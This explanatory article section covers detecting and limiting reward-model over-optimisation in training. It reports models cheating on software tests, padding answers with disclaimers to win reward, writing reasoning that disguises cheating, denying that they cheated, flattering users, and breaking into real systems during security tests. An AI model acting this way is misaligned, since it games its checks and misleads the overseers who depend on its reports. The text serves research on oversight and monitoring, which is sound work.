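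Cheating can also make a model's abilities impossible to measure. The evaluation group METR estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat.

### Signs that the judge is failing

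The clearest sign that the judge is being fooled is that its scores keep rising while blind expert ratings do not. To check for this, a developer can save the model at regular intervals, have each version answer the same 100 prompts, and ask experts to rate the answers without knowing which version wrote them. In the cover-letter example, the judge's average score rises from 0.99 to 1.07 between rounds 4 and 10, while the share of accurate letters falls from 84 to 67 percent. With 100 letters from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so this 17-point fall would stand out but the fall of less than 3 points by round 6 would not. The developer should therefore compare each version with the best earlier one as well as the one just before it.

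The experts also need something the training judge lacks, such as the applicant's original letter, an answer key or more time. Otherwise the same answers may fool them too.

A second warning sign is that answers grow longer, especially when the task is to shorten something. The developer can compare new and old answers of similar length. If the improvement disappears, the model has mostly learned to write more. Penalising length does not reliably fix this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a correction for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

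Other habits show up only when someone reads the answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments responsible.

Growing disagreement between separate judges is a useful warning sign because we can measure it without experts. If two judges disagree about which answer is better in 30 percent of pairs, at least one is wrong each time, so one judge must be wrong in at least 15 percent of all pairs. If they disagreed in only 10 percent of pairs before training, the model has probably moved towards answers that one of them can't assess. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both judges may make the same mistake.

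Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to trying to cheat, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

### What the KL penalty can do

The KL penalty limits how far training can move the model toward outputs that exploit the judge's mistakes. In the cover-letter example, k rounds of training produce exactly the model that is best under a penalty of β = 1/k. Training therefore ends at the row for round 4 when β is 0.25, and at the row for round 20 when β is 0.05. No setting of β produces more than 84 percent accurate letters, and only a better judge could raise that limit.

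Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it. They caution that this may depend on the training settings.

The developer still needs expert ratings to find a good value for β. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the permitted divergence as a limit that should depend on how many comparisons the judge learned from.

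A penalty doesn't necessarily prevent cheating, because cheating may take only a small change in behaviour. Most of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained with a penalty still learned to cheat. With a stronger penalty, the models were more likely to write reasoning that looked like a proper solution, which made the cheating harder to spot.

### Fresh labels and separate judges

Fresh labels correct mistakes that were too rare to notice at the start. By round 10 of the example, 44 percent of random pairs contain one accurate letter and one inflated one. If recruiters label a few hundred of these pairs with the original letters beside them, a new reward model can learn to score inflated claims lower.

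New labels don't help if the people who give them make the same mistake as the judge. Recruiters who see only the shortened letters may prefer the inflated ones too. The GPT-4o update used thumbs-up ratings from real users, and the updated model still flattered users more.

Using separate judges for training and testing can reveal over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it. The test judge also becomes less reliable the more it is used to select models. If a developer tests 50 versions of a model and releases the one that the test judge scores highest, the choice also favours versions that benefit from the judge's mistakes. Experts should therefore do a final check on prompts that weren't used in training or in choosing between versions.

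When the judge is a program, the developer can often fix the fault directly. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026 and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It still found faulty environments in use because human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

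### Critiques that help people find faults

A critic can also help by pointing out possible faults for people to confirm. A recruiter who is told that the original wording was *helped to run* can confirm the problem in seconds. The critic may still miss faults, and a persuasive but mistaken critique can make a judge less accurate.

Evidence that such help works is mixed. The experiment Leike cited found a benefit, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that the forms of assistance it tested gave no overall advantage over just letting people consult the model whose answers they were judging. In its two studies, the questions covered subjects where people were unlikely to know more than the model. The model was already highly accurate, which left people little room to improve on it.

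*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes using a weaker model's critiques to train a stronger one. The stronger model revises its answer after reading each critique, and training uses the critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. This filters out bad critiques but requires a known correct answer, so it would work for mathematics problems with an answer key but not for deciding which cover letter is more persuasive.

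### Whether judging can keep up

As models improve, their faults may become harder to find, but critics may also get better at finding them. This is a practical version of the dispute between Leike and Wentworth, and the evidence so far partly supports both positions.

People can still sometimes measure a model's accuracy on a task they can't solve themselves. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses experts who can only rule out wrong answers in their own fields. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model with accuracy a will pick the ruled-out option with probability (1 − a)/3, so if it picks that option 10 percent of the time, its accuracy is 70 percent. This gives a reliable average over many questions, but it can't certify any single answer.

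Newer models do not always cheat more. Claude Opus 5 averaged 48.8 percent on the nine *CheatBench* categories that use agents, while the later Opus 5.5 averaged about 11 percent. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat. AISI can often catch cheating by combining an automated monitor with human review.

However, AISI expects these methods to become less effective as models improve. On matched *CheatBench* tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer models did, and acted on fewer of those they found. After Claude models broke into real systems during security tests in 2026, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

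More ambitious ways of helping the judge remain largely untested. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge, and finds that the support for it is mainly theoretical. There is better evidence for scoring individual steps, but most of it comes from mathematics and programming, where a judge can check each step against a definite standard.

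A model's critiques of an answer are therefore most trustworthy when a person can check each reported fault against something the model didn't write, such as a source document or a program's output. A developer can test whether critiques still help people judge a particular chatbot. Experts with plenty of time first find, say, 50 answers from the latest version that contain serious faults, and mix them with 50 good ones. Ordinary judges then assess half of each set with critiques and half without. If they catch 18 of 25 faulty answers with critiques and 10 of 25 without, and reject no more of the good ones, the critiques are helping. The developer should repeat the test as training goes on, using faults from the newest answers. If the advantage disappears, going back to the last version the judges could assess is safer than continuing to train on their verdicts.
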